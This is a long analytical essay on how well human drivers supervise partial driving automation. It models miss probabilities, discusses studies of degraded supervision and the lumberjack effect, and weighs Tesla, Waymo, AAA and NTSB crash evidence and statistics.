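The two simulator studies provide little evidence about drivers who have stopped expecting failures. George and colleagues warned drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed in every drive. Wang and colleagues gave each driver a practice failure and then six real ones on a single route. Drivers in both studies had good reason to doubt the car, whereas many drivers on the Volvo test track did not doubt it.

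### The miss probability of an attentive driver

The earlier examples set m1, the miss probability for an attentive driver, at 1 percent, but nobody has measured the real figure on public roads. The 28 percent from the test track cannot replace it, because the researchers chose a hazard that appeared late and that a trusting driver could expect the car to handle. Many critical failures are more obvious or give the driver more time, such as a slow drift toward a barrier. Even so, when 16 of the 76 Volvo drivers also experienced a drift into the next lane halfway through their drive, six of them did not steer back.

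A small share of difficult failures is enough to matter. Suppose that attentive drivers miss 1 percent of most critical failures, but that one failure in 20 resembles the one on the test track, and they miss 28 percent of those. Then

m1 = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.0235

With one critical failure per 1,000 miles, a driver who never looked away would go about 43,000 miles between crashes, compared with 100,000 in the earlier example.

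## When better automation makes the supervised car less safe

A software update that halves the critical failure rate, λ, also halves the crash rate if drivers keep catching the same share of failures. If drivers catch a smaller share because failures have become rarer, the crash rate falls by less than half and could even rise. Koopman and Osyk described this possibility for test drivers, who are paid to supervise prototype self-driving cars on public roads.

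They distinguish five regions by how often the automation fails.

| How often the automation fails | What to expect of the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Every few seconds | Should end the test, because the car isn't ready for public roads |
| Moderately often | Stays alert, since another failure is likely soon, but may tire or respond badly |
| Infrequently | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
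| Very infrequently, and usually with a warning | May cope even if fairly disengaged, given enough notice |
| Practically never | Has almost nothing to do unless the automation is worse than expected |

Koopman and Osyk expect supervisors to become less reliable with each step down the table. They consider infrequent failures the most dangerous, because these are still common enough to cause many crashes but too rare to keep supervisors alert. Koopman calls this the "valley of degraded supervision." Safety recovers beyond this valley partly because failures become even rarer, and partly because the system detects most of its own failures and warns the supervisor. A car could get the first improvement without the second.

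Koopman and Osyk argue that a company should tighten its rules for test drivers while its cars' failures go from moderately frequent to infrequent, even though the improvement might tempt it to relax them. They also argue that the company should recheck its safety case as the software matures.

Their curves are hypothetical. If supervision deteriorates quickly, the supervised car is for a time less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver, but it avoids that stage if supervision holds up better. They suggest a similar analysis could work for highly capable driver-assistance systems sold to the public. But an employer can train test drivers and limit their shifts, and a carmaker can't do that with its customers.

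### How much worse the supervisor has to get

The earlier formula, λm + h, treated the miss probability m as fixed. If m depends on how often the automation fails, and h is small enough to ignore, the crash rate is

λ · m(λ)

Suppose an update makes failures ten times rarer. If drivers become five times as likely to miss each one, the crash rate is 5/10 of what it was, so the car is safer despite the worse supervision. If they become 20 times as likely to miss each one, the crash rate doubles. Better automation therefore makes the pair less safe only if m grows by a larger factor than λ shrinks. For a smooth curve, the condition is

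−λ · m′(λ) / m(λ) > 1

where m′ is the slope of m. In other words, a 1 percent fall in λ has to raise m by more than 1 percent.

The numbers in this table are invented to show what such a dip could look like.

| Miles per critical failure | Miss probability, m | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 million |

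When the distance between failures grows from 100 to 1,000 miles, m grows 50-fold, so the supervised car crashes five times as often. From 1,000 to 10,000 miles, m grows only fivefold, so the car crashes half as often. If a human driving alone went 30,000 miles between crashes, the supervised car would be safer than that driver at first, then less safe, and finally much safer as the automation improved.

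If h is negligible, the pair can't crash more often than the automation alone, because m can't exceed 1. Their crash rates converge as m approaches 1. This upper bound also limits how long a dip in safety can last. The pair in the first row goes 100,000 miles between crashes, so once the automation alone can go that far between failures, the pair must be at least as safe as it was at the start.

A large dip in safety also requires a supervisor who was very good to begin with. The driver in the first row misses only one failure in 10,000, so m has a lot of room to grow. Drivers on the Volvo test track hit the object 28 percent of the time, so for failures like that one, m could grow at most 3.6-fold. Making such failures ten times rarer would therefore reduce crashes even if drivers missed every one.

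The share of failures that drivers miss, m, can rise even if drivers pay as much attention as before. Suppose a car has 100 critical failures in 100,000 miles, 90 obvious and 10 subtle. Drivers miss 1 percent of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, which causes 5.9 crashes on average. If an update then eliminates all the obvious failures, m rises from 5.9 percent to 50 percent, but crashes fall to five. Removing failures can't make the car less safe by itself. Drivers would also have to get worse at handling the remaining failures, or the update would have to introduce new ones.

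Search experiments that imitated airport screening show how hard this condition is to meet. When targets became 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so missed targets fell from 35 per 1,000 images to 3. Evidence that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare is therefore not enough to show that rarer failures are more dangerous overall.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

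Some of the research cited for this trade-off varies how much of a task the machine does, which psychologists call the *degree of automation*. At a low degree, a machine might only highlight relevant information. At a high degree, it might interpret the information, choose an action and carry it out. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people did better while it worked, but they did worse and were less aware of the situation when it failed. They call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

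Nine of the experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and their performance was −0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance got worse with more automation in five experiments, was practically unrelated to it in three, and improved in one.

The decline was much steeper, with an average correlation of −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only supplied or analyzed information with automation that also selected actions. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation. If so, drivers should cope less well when lane centering fails than when a lane-departure warning fails. However, only two of the experiments that made this comparison also measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a firm rule.

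Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks, mostly performed by students, would apply to experts doing complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested crews of licensed nuclear operators on realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, varying the degree of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and neither workload nor performance during failures showed the expected effects.

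Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in the plant rather than in the automation. The automation helped crews follow procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and a valve in that system didn't close. The automation kept working, so there was little reason to expect more of it to make crews worse at dealing with the valve. A comparable test in a car would be a tire blowout while the automation steers correctly. That test would be little help in predicting how a driver responds when the automation steers toward a barrier.

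The reply raised other problems too. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew their current values. The study had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The operators' ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch with the process when the automation did more.

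The objection about the valve seems strong enough that the nuclear study can't rule out a lumberjack effect. But the reply doesn't resolve Jamieson and Skraaning's broader doubt, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect holds in complex real work is an open question. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning made the stronger claim that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so designers can't simply deduce performance in one from data on the other. Driving is hard to place in this debate because experienced drivers have far more practice at their task than students have at a laboratory game, but they don't work in trained crews with written procedures.

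Even if the effect applies fully to driving, it doesn't establish a safety dip. The experiments measured how well people coped after a failure, which bears on m, but didn't multiply that by how often each kind of automation would fail. They are most relevant when a carmaker automates more of the driving, such as by adding automated steering to speed control or city driving to highway driving, and less relevant to an update that makes the same features fail less often.

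### Recruiters with a better assistant

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the reliability of the machine in an office task. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so he could check every decision.

Some recruiters got no AI recommendations. The others got recommendations that were nearly perfect, right about 85 percent of the time, or right about 75 percent of the time. The instructions included the AI's accuracy, and recruiters practiced with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted.

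Recruiters with the AI that was 85 percent accurate followed its advice about 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those with the less accurate AI. They spent about 19 seconds on each application, while those with the less accurate AI spent about 30 and those with no AI spent about 20. So the better AI saved almost no time, and the gap between the two AI groups came mainly from the worse AI slowing recruiters down. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to reveal more information.

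The headline finding, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, is less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's figures that recruiters made the right decision about 75 percent of the time with the worse AI, 74 percent with the better one and 72 percent with none. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher than the group with the better one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", a description that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

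Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to. He also points out that the instructions described the better AI in warmer terms, as well as giving it a higher accuracy figure. The warmer wording alone might have made recruiters relax, in which case describing the AI differently could solve the problem without making the AI any worse.

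His main objection is that the 85 percent AI would have done far better without the recruiters. Their involvement raised the error rate from 15 percent to about 26 percent, so they must have overruled correct advice in at least one decision in ten. In the driving formula, those errors are counted in h, which the condition for a dip leaves out. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation without checking would have done better, whereas a driver who isn't watching during a critical failure crashes. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that people adjust their effort to a machine's apparent quality, but a poor guide to how that affects road safety.

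### Why a worse machine can be better in theory

Dell'Acqua also built a mathematical model of the trade-off. For each candidate, the AI gives a signal that may be strong or weak. The person can follow it or make an effort to find the right answer, which Dell'Acqua assumes always succeeds. The table applies his formulas to a case where half of the candidates are good and the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The person then checks only if the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

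| AI alone is wrong | Decisions the person leaves to the AI | Person and AI together are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 3.1% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.03% |

With a useless AI, the person checks everything and makes no mistakes. When the AI's error rate halves from 25 to 12.5 percent, the share of its errors that the person misses more than triples, from 4 to 12.5 percent. This meets the condition for a dip, so total errors rise.

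The person still benefits from the better AI, because the saved effort outweighs the extra errors. A driver could likewise be happier with an update that makes the road more dangerous, especially if other people suffer part of the harm from crashes.

The model assumes that a person who tries is always right, which makes a dip in accuracy almost inevitable. Dell'Acqua notes that with fallible people, accuracy would start lower and end higher, but could still dip in between. The person in the model also knows when the AI is unsure and can check those cases, whereas a driver gets no such signal when the automation fails silently.

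The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans had reached a related conclusion by modeling an organization that decides how much to invest in an AI's reliability and whether the AI or an employee makes the final decision. The employee can work to find out which option is better, but has less reason to do so if the AI usually decides well. An organization that needs this effort may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or leave the decision to the employee. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) likens the danger to people falling asleep at the wheel, and quotes Athey as saying that organizations must change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs.

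An example with invented numbers shows how motivation matters. Suppose that an employee will check 100 decisions only for at least $120, that checking finds 90 percent of the AI's errors, and that the employer pays $10 for each error found. If the AI makes 20 errors, the employee can earn $180 by checking, so they check and two errors remain. If a better AI makes 10 errors, the employee could earn only $90, so they don't check and all 10 remain.

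The employer could go back to the worse AI or raise the bonus to $14. With the higher bonus, checking earns $126 with the better AI, only one error remains, and the employer spends less on bonuses than with the worse AI. A less reliable machine is attractive here only if the employer can't motivate the employee in some other way. Drivers already have a strong motive to avoid a crash, but they don't know how often the automation will fail, and a carmaker has no obvious way to pay them for watching.

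### What is known about drivers

Nobody has measured drivers' miss probability in traffic at several different critical failure rates, which would be necessary to see a dip directly. Most studies compare partial automation with manual driving, rather than better automation with worse. Even for that comparison, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings in the literature. Some studies, for example, find many more glances away from the road with the automation on, while others do not.

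The Virginia Tech test-track study varied how well the same car steered and found no measurable effect on drivers' response times. But a single session could not reveal an effect that takes weeks to develop.

The cockpit experiments by Parasuraman's group covered a wider range of reliability, and their results don't support a simple dip either. People caught about the same share of the automation's misses whether it missed two problems per block or seven. If m was the same in both cases, the better automation would have left about 71 percent fewer problems uncorrected. But m could still climb steeply at the much lower failure rates of cars on sale.

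In those experiments, whether the automation's performance varied made more difference than how reliable it was. This matters for cars because drivers judge the automation by what they can see, such as jerky braking or clumsy lane changes, and critical failures may be too rare for most drivers to have seen one. An update could remove the small annoyances without preventing any critical failures. If m then rose from 2 to 10 percent while λ stayed at one critical failure per 1,000 miles, the distance between crashes would fall from 50,000 miles to 10,000. Fridman's suggestion that Autopilot's early imperfections helped keep drivers alert fits this possibility, but his study didn't test it.

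Drivers' habits may also lag behind the software. After a real improvement, drivers may stay careful for a while, so the car would be safer than it will be once they relax. A faulty update could be especially dangerous at first, while drivers still trust the car too much. Suppose they are used to a car that fails once in 10,000 miles, and miss half of its failures, as in the invented table. If an update makes it fail once in 1,000 miles again and drivers don't notice, the distance between crashes drops from 20,000 miles to 2,000. In the table, a car with the same failure rate goes 10,000 miles between crashes, five times as far, because its drivers have had time to adjust to it.

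## Measuring the gap on public roads

To measure the reliability gap directly, researchers would need the crash rates of the same cars on the same roads with and without a supervising driver. They can't send ordinary Level 2 cars out unwatched, so they have to estimate λ while drivers are still preventing crashes. A crash count alone isn't enough, however many miles it covers, because it gives only the combined rate, λm + h.

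Real crash records also include crashes that the formula leaves out. If another car rear-ends a Level 2 car waiting at a light, the automation made no error and a supervisor could have done little about it. Such a crash counts toward the total but belongs to neither λm nor h. For a fleet that drives slowly and cautiously, these crashes may make up most of the total.

### Replaying the interventions

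The missing information lies in the interventions that worked. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in a million miles, and its engineers work out that 190 of the drivers' interventions prevented a crash. If h is negligible, the automation had 200 critical failures, so

λ = 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or one per 5,000 miles

m = 10 ÷ 200 = 5 percent

The pair goes 100,000 miles between crashes, 20 times as far as the automation would alone.

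Counting interventions also makes the estimates more precise. From the 10 crashes alone, the true average distance between crashes could be about 54,000 to 209,000 miles (the 95 percent range). Using the 200 failures, we can estimate that λ is between one per 4,400 miles and one per 5,800 miles, and that m is between about 2.4 and 9 percent.

Engineers replay interventions in a simulator to find out which ones prevented a crash. They load the car's recording up to the moment of the takeover, leave the automation in control and see whether the car hits anything. Predicting how other road users would have reacted is the hard part. If a simulated cyclist repeats the recorded path, the car may hit him even though the real cyclist would have braked. Engineers therefore need a model of how people react, and often they can only estimate the probability of a crash. Ten interventions with a 30 percent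 chance of a crash each would count as three prevented crashes.

Small errors in the replay can greatly distort the estimates, because most interventions are unnecessary. Suppose the drivers in the example intervened 10,000 times. If the simulator wrongly predicts a crash for 1 percent of the 9,810 unnecessary interventions, it adds about 98 failures that would not have happened. The estimate of λ rises by about half, to 298 per million miles, and m falls to 3.4 percent, making the automation look worse than it is and the drivers look better.

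Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a count of this kind in 2020. It covered about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. There were 18 actual contacts, and simulations predicted 29 more if the operators had not taken over. Nearly all 47 involved a mistake by another road user, and an operator can't do much about a car coming from behind. So 18 out of 47, or 38 percent, is not a reliable estimate of the share of critical failures that the operators missed. Analysts have to exclude crashes that the automation did not cause before they calculate m.

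Replay can't reveal failures in situations the automation never faced. If a driver always takes over before a confusing junction, the data won't show how the automation handles it. The resulting λ applies to the roads where people let the automation drive, and it could be much higher if the car had to complete whole trips alone.

### Disengagements and AAA's road tests

Counting disengagements is much easier than replaying them. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report theirs, and journalists often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. A company ranks lower if its test drivers take over at the first doubt or if it tests on difficult streets, even if its software is no worse. The count can also fall because supervision is getting worse. A driver who notices half as many problems will switch the system off about half as often, which looks the same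 in the count as an improvement in the software.

Engineers from AAA, the US motoring organization, tested five cars whose Level 2 systems can handle traffic jams and recorded a "notable event" whenever a system failed to handle the driving conditions. AAA Mountain West Group (2025) reports one event every 3.2 miles, or every nine minutes. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) breaks the events down by type.

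| Event | Number | Driver intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a car cutting in | 199 | 90% |
| Poor lane centering | 151 | 73% |
| Did not start again after a stop | 71 | 100% |
| Steering or speed control switched off | 57 | 96% |
| Did not slow down enough | 43 | 70% |
| Other | 12 | 50% |

The engineers intervened in 451 of the 533 events, or about once every 3.8 miles. They cannot have prevented crashes more often than that, and probably did so far less often. A car that stays still when traffic moves off needs a press of the pedal, but nobody is in immediate danger. The engineers also left more than a quarter of the lane-centering problems alone, presumably because they could see that the car would recover. Even a real failure to brake in a traffic jam usually risks minor damage to the car rather than a death.

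The cars that required hands on the wheel had an event every 2.3 miles, three times as often as the hands-free cars. A likely explanation is that carmakers allow hands-free driving only with their better systems.

AAA's figures are most useful for judging what supervising these cars is like. A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes gets frequent reminders to watch it. To estimate λ from the same data, AAA would have to replay the 451 interventions, and the estimate would apply only to heavy traffic.

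### Insurance claims

Using insurance claims avoids having to judge whether an intervention was necessary. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organization, compares claims for cars with and without a given feature. IIHS relied partly on such data when it found little evidence that partial automation reduces crashes.

Claims data show whether a car has the system but usually not whether the driver was using it, which dilutes any effect. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies the company prepared for European regulators, reports that cars with its newest hardware drove about 1.9 billion miles on Full Self-Driving (FSD) in North America in 2025. That was only about 7 percent of the miles in the comparison. If the system halved the crash rate whenever it was on, total crashes in such a fleet would fall by about 3.5 percent. Differences in who buys which car could easily hide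 an effect that small.

Carmakers also tend to sell lane centering together with automatic emergency braking and other features that work during manual driving. If cars with the package have fewer claims, analysts must work out which features caused the reduction. Finding no reduction in claims is therefore weak evidence that partial automation has no effect, but stronger evidence against very large benefits, at least for systems that people use for much of their driving. Claims, like any crash count, also do not measure λ.

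### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more data than anyone else on drivers supervising automation in cities. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's early 2026 count of 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one per 5.3 million miles. A major collision is broadly one in which airbags or other restraints deploy.

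With 830 events, sampling error is small, and the 95 percent range is about 5.0 to 5.7 million supervised miles per major collision. If h is negligible, the automation alone would have a major collision every 53,000 miles if drivers miss 1 percent of critical failures, or about every 2.7 million miles if they miss half. Another ten billion supervised miles would narrow the range around 5.3 million but wouldn't help determine which of these two estimates is closer to the truth.

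In its submission, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the collision figures, and argues that regulators should not judge the system by its maneuvers alone. This is a reasonable way to assess a supervised car, but not an unsupervised one.

They may still show that supervised FSD is safer than manual driving. The best comparison is with people driving Teslas manually with safety features such as emergency braking. Against that group, the submission reports 69 percent fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50 percent fewer on urban collector roads and 40 percent fewer on local streets. Comparing within each road type matters because FSD did 63 percent of its miles on highways and manual drivers only 46 percent. If crashes were three times as common per mile off the highway and FSD made no difference on any road, an overall comparison would still show FSD crashing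 17 percent less often.

Within each road type, drivers choose when to turn the system on, and Tesla states that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people take over when it starts to snow, the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving. A 69 percent reduction would be hard to explain by these choices alone, so some real benefit seems plausible. They could more easily explain a 40 percent reduction on quiet streets.

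Tesla's submission also reports that 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes with FSD on came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. The company presents this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive. At best, the figure helps estimate how often drivers are watching, and watching does not always prevent a collision, since many of the Volvo drivers who hit the object on the test track had been watching.

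### The comparison with the average American car

Most of the criticism concerns a different comparison, the one behind the claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Tesla estimates a US average by dividing federal mileage figures by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing. According to CNA's *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*, researchers told Reuters that this compares airbag crashes in Teslas with a US rate that includes much milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features.

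Tesla replies that no federal database matches its own definition and that the towing sample comes closest. The alternatives contain mostly property-damage crashes or only fatal ones. Tesla concedes that the remaining differences could raise or lower the US average. The federal data have no comparable highway breakdown, so Tesla divides the national rate between highways and other roads using the proportions among its own manual drivers, who may not be typical.

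Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, rejects all the claims in Tesla's November 2025 release and considers it marketing. That seems fair for the comparison with the US average. The objections about older cars and milder crashes weaken the comparison with manually driven Teslas much less. The validity of that comparison depends on when people choose to use the system.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data. They also objected to how Tesla attributes crashes. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Falls* explains that Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Suppose the car drifts toward a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel, overcorrects and hits something eight seconds later. Tesla would class this as manual driving,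 though the automation failed first. NHTSA's count would include it, along with some crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

The senators want every company to report its mileage and any safety incidents that did not end in a crash. A replay requires data from such incidents, so this rule could eventually make λ and m public if companies recorded the incidents in enough detail. Tesla has withheld much of what it already files by marking it as confidential business information.

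The public versions of the newest federal crash reports lack those details. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed with the company's driver assistance on from January to September 2026. Crashes off the highway rose 186 percent from a year earlier, and highway crashes rose 160 percent. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven and notes that more of the driving is now in cities. More city driving could explain a rise in the overall crash rate, but not in the highway rate. Either worse software on highways or less careful drivers could produce the same crash counts.

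### Taking the monitor out of the robotaxi

Tesla's robotaxis seem to offer a direct view of the gap. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the automation, and Tesla began removing these monitors on January 22, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the monitored cars had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about once every 57,000 miles. On July 22, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents," according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026).

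At the monitored rate, we would expect about 6.7 crashes in 380,000 miles, and the chance of none would be about one in 800. This doesn't show that the cars became safer when the monitors left, because "notable" and "reported" incidents are different categories. Fox Business quotes Elluswamy as saying that the reported incidents involved others hitting stationary robotaxis. Motorhead finds three driverless crashes a month in the federal data from May through July, or six by the end of June, which is about what the monitored rate would predict.

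Tesla did not define "notable." If it means someone was hurt, the monitored cars also had very few notable incidents. In CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, two of the 14 crashes caused injuries, both minor. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 39 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

Later federal data give a larger sample. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one per 83,000 miles. This is somewhat better than the rate with monitors, one per 57,000 miles, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

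Monitors may still have prevented many crashes. Electrek pointed out in 2025, when the fleet had covered 250,000 miles, that there was no data on how often they did. The software has changed since then, and Tesla could choose when and where to drop the monitors. Most of the reported crashes also seem to be ones a monitor could do little to prevent. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays Electrek's analysis of 43 robotaxi reports, gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. If most reports describe someone else backing into a stopped car, their number will stay about the same with or without a monitor.

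A person can also drive a driverless robotaxi remotely. Motorhead identifies five crashes with a remote operator at the controls, three of them since January 22. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two from the monitored period. In one, the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence. In the other, the operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Such crashes count toward h. In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, but nothing suggests that it would have crashed if left alone.

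The robotaxi record is a poor estimate of λ for the FSD that Tesla sells to drivers, because the robotaxis use a modified version on selected streets and stay off highways. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that Tesla's new Cybercab had four low-speed crashes in the robotaxi service and four more during tests with a human driver and driver assistance on. One of the test crashes was a 53 mph collision on a Philadelphia highway, a type of road that the robotaxi record doesn't cover.

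### What zero events can show

A record without events is compatible with any rate low enough for the fleet to have been lucky. If notable incidents occur at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in M miles is

e^(−rM)

This probability falls to 5 percent when rM is about 3. At 95 percent confidence, Tesla's July record of M = 380,000 miles rules out only rates above about one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

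By October Tesla had a stronger case. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* summarizes a company report covering 3.1 million driverless miles from January 22 to October 18, during which there were no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over the same distance. If the robotaxis crashed at those rates, the chance of no injury crashes would be about one in 9,000, and the chance of no airbag deployments about one in 60.

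Motorhead counts one driverless crash in the federal data, in August or September, that put someone in the hospital, which casts doubt on Tesla's report of zero injury crashes. One such crash would still leave the robotaxis well below the 9.1 estimated for human drivers, so the discrepancy hurts Tesla's credibility more than it changes the comparison. The human estimate matters more to the comparison, because it has to reflect the slow streets where these cars operate.

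An overall count of zero injuries is also weak evidence about particular conditions. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. With no injuries over that distance, the data rule out only rates above one injury crash per 38,000 miles in rain, which is far worse than an ordinary human driver's rate.

Crash-free supervised miles are weaker evidence about the automation than crash-free driverless miles. Tesla reports 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision due to FSD's performance, but company drivers were supervising. Those miles put an upper limit on λm but leave λ almost unconstrained. In December, Tesla announced more than 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Until Tesla separates supervised from unsupervised miles, nobody can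 use that total to calculate an unsupervised crash rate.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the largest record of driving without anyone at the wheel, at 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Because there is no supervisor to prevent crashes, its crash rate directly measures the performance of a fully autonomous system. Waymo compares that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same cities.

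| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo does its own analysis, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and lists them so that others can check the result. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo raised the benchmark to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

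The choice of roads has a larger effect. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so moving a fleet from Phoenix to San Francisco could more than triple its expected injury crashes. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rates exclude freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover how the cars perform there.

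The crash counts also include crashes that weren't the car's fault. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the predicted 169. One would expect this pattern from a car that rarely makes mistakes at intersections but can't stop other people from hitting it. Counting only crashes that were the car's fault would make Waymo look better still, but someone would have to assign fault in both the Waymo and the human data.

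Crash definitions are the biggest problem in comparing Tesla with Waymo. Electrek once compared Tesla's rate of one crash per 62,500 miles with human monitors to Waymo's rate of one per 98,600 miles without them. Both figures come from federal reports, which companies must file for any contact that causes or allegedly causes property damage. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A ratio of such counts depends heavily on how often the cars sit in traffic or drive through tight parking lots.

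Injury crashes are a fairer basis for comparison, but Tesla has driven too few driverless miles to show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles. It would have none about 12 percent of the time and exactly one about a quarter of the time. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with its cars being as safe as Waymo's, somewhat safer, or somewhat less safe.

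### How many miles are enough

The rarer an event is, the farther a fleet must drive to estimate how often it happens. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once per given distance on average, a fleet must drive about three times that distance without one.

| Rate to rule out | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|
| One per 100,000 miles | 300,000 |
| One per million miles | 3 million |
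| One per 80 million miles (roughly the US rate of traffic deaths) | 240 million |

A single event raises the multiple from 3.0 to about 4.7. Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much longer than ruling out a disastrous crash rate. A car with 20 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing that it was better, because small numbers of deaths vary widely by chance.

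Studying interventions can shorten this considerably for supervised cars. In the example at the start, a million miles produced 10 crashes but 200 critical failures. Companies that log every takeover already have most of the data, although the accuracy of a replay depends on its model of what would have happened without the takeover.

All these calculations assume that the rate stays the same as the miles add up, but it will change if the company keeps changing the software or the service. TecnoAndroid reports that Tesla has extended its Austin rides to midnight and expects its next version, FSD v15, to allow service around the clock. Miles that an older version drove mostly by day will be of limited use for predicting how the new version drives after midnight.

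## What crash investigations found

Investigators can sometimes use a car's recordings to work out why the driver and the automation both failed to respond to the same hazard, which a crash count doesn't show. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two of the best-documented cases, fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph.

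### Two Fords and three stopped cars

BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. Cruise control or automatic emergency braking can slow the car if something blocks the lane.

Ford designed the cruise control so that, when the car was travelling above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily on a highway is also dangerous. Emergency braking could still activate, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar-and-camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at highway speed in the dark. At night and at these speeds, the driver was therefore almost the only protection against hitting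 a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cutoff, and drivers could easily miss it in everyday use because the same car can brake for stopped traffic at lower speeds.

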